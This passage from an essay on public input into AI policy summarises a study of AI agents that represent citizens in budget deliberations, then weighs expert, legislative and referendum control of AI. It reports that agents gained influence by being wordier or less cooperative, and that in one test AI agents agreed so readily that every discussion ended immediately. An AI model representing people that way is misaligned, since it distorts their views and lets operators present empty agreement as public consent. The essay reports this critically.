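Most people will never sit on a panel. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part for them. An agent interviews a person about an issue, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Unlike the artificial participants in the Korean nuclear simulation, these agents start from what a real person said in an interview.

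In the main experiment, 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent in their place, or giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, with satisfaction 68 percent of the way from the level for the single AI to the level for taking part in person.

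Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how closely the group's budget matched the one each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group settles on 25 percent for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. Agents scored higher when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those based on the other four models, and agents based on Mistral had less. A citizen's political influence could therefore depend on which chatbot she uses and how well she instructs it.

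In an earlier and more worrying test, AI agents held 1,000 discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents, and they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. A company could truthfully report 1,000 deliberations that all ended in agreement, although no member of the public had taken part. Privacy is also a problem, because whoever runs the agents would hold a detailed record of each person's political views. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. That seems right, and a government should not let an AI company's own model represent the public on rules for that company.

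### How far should opinion bind?

These remedies would give officials a more accurate picture of public opinion, but officials would still have to decide when to follow it.

The case for leaving decisions about AI to experts is that it is technical, fast-moving and possibly very dangerous. Airline passengers don't vote on how far apart planes must fly. Experts can study confidential tests, act within days, and stick to a decision when an advertising campaign or a scare moves the polls. But their expertise covers only part of the decision. If they all agreed that a new system had a 50 percent chance of curing a common cancer and a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, their knowledge of computer science wouldn't settle whether to build it. Many AI experts also work for AI companies or receive money from them, so an independent panel would be harder to assemble than one on air traffic.

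Elected bodies can weigh such trade-offs, compel witnesses to testify, and be voted out. In 1774, the British politician Edmund Burke told voters in Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement, and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On this view, a legislator who learns in a closed briefing that a model is unsafe should vote to stop it even if most of her voters want it. That assumes she gets the briefing and isn't voting out of fear of a super PAC. Because elections cover many issues at once, a legislator who won in 2026 by promising lower prices has the authority to vote on AI, but knows little about what her voters want done about it.

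Supporters of direct consent reply that nobody gave such a legislator permission to gamble with everyone's lives. Several countries require a referendum to change their constitution, and building superintelligence could change people's lives far more than a constitutional amendment. But a referendum is open to the kind of campaign that companies ran for Proposition 22, and it lets a majority accept a risk on behalf of a minority that refuses it. Requiring everybody's consent would protect that minority but would let one person veto anything.

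One compromise is to make stopping a project easier than approving it. A legislature could halt a dangerous project by ordinary vote, on expert advice, while permission to build superintelligence would also need a referendum, held after voters had heard both sides. The two are treated differently because a government can reverse a mistaken pause but may not be able to reverse a mistaken launch. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure, so this rule makes sense only for systems that might cause irreversible harm.

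All these arrangements leave out most of the world. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and about four-fifths of humanity lives elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. No institution could run such a vote, and many governments don't represent the people they would speak for. People who invoke global consent to slow AI down might also dislike the result, since Ipsos found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America than in North America.

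Treaties are the most realistic way to give other countries some influence. A large market such as the EU can also set conditions on what companies sell there, but it has much less control over a model that a company uses only at its headquarters in San Francisco.
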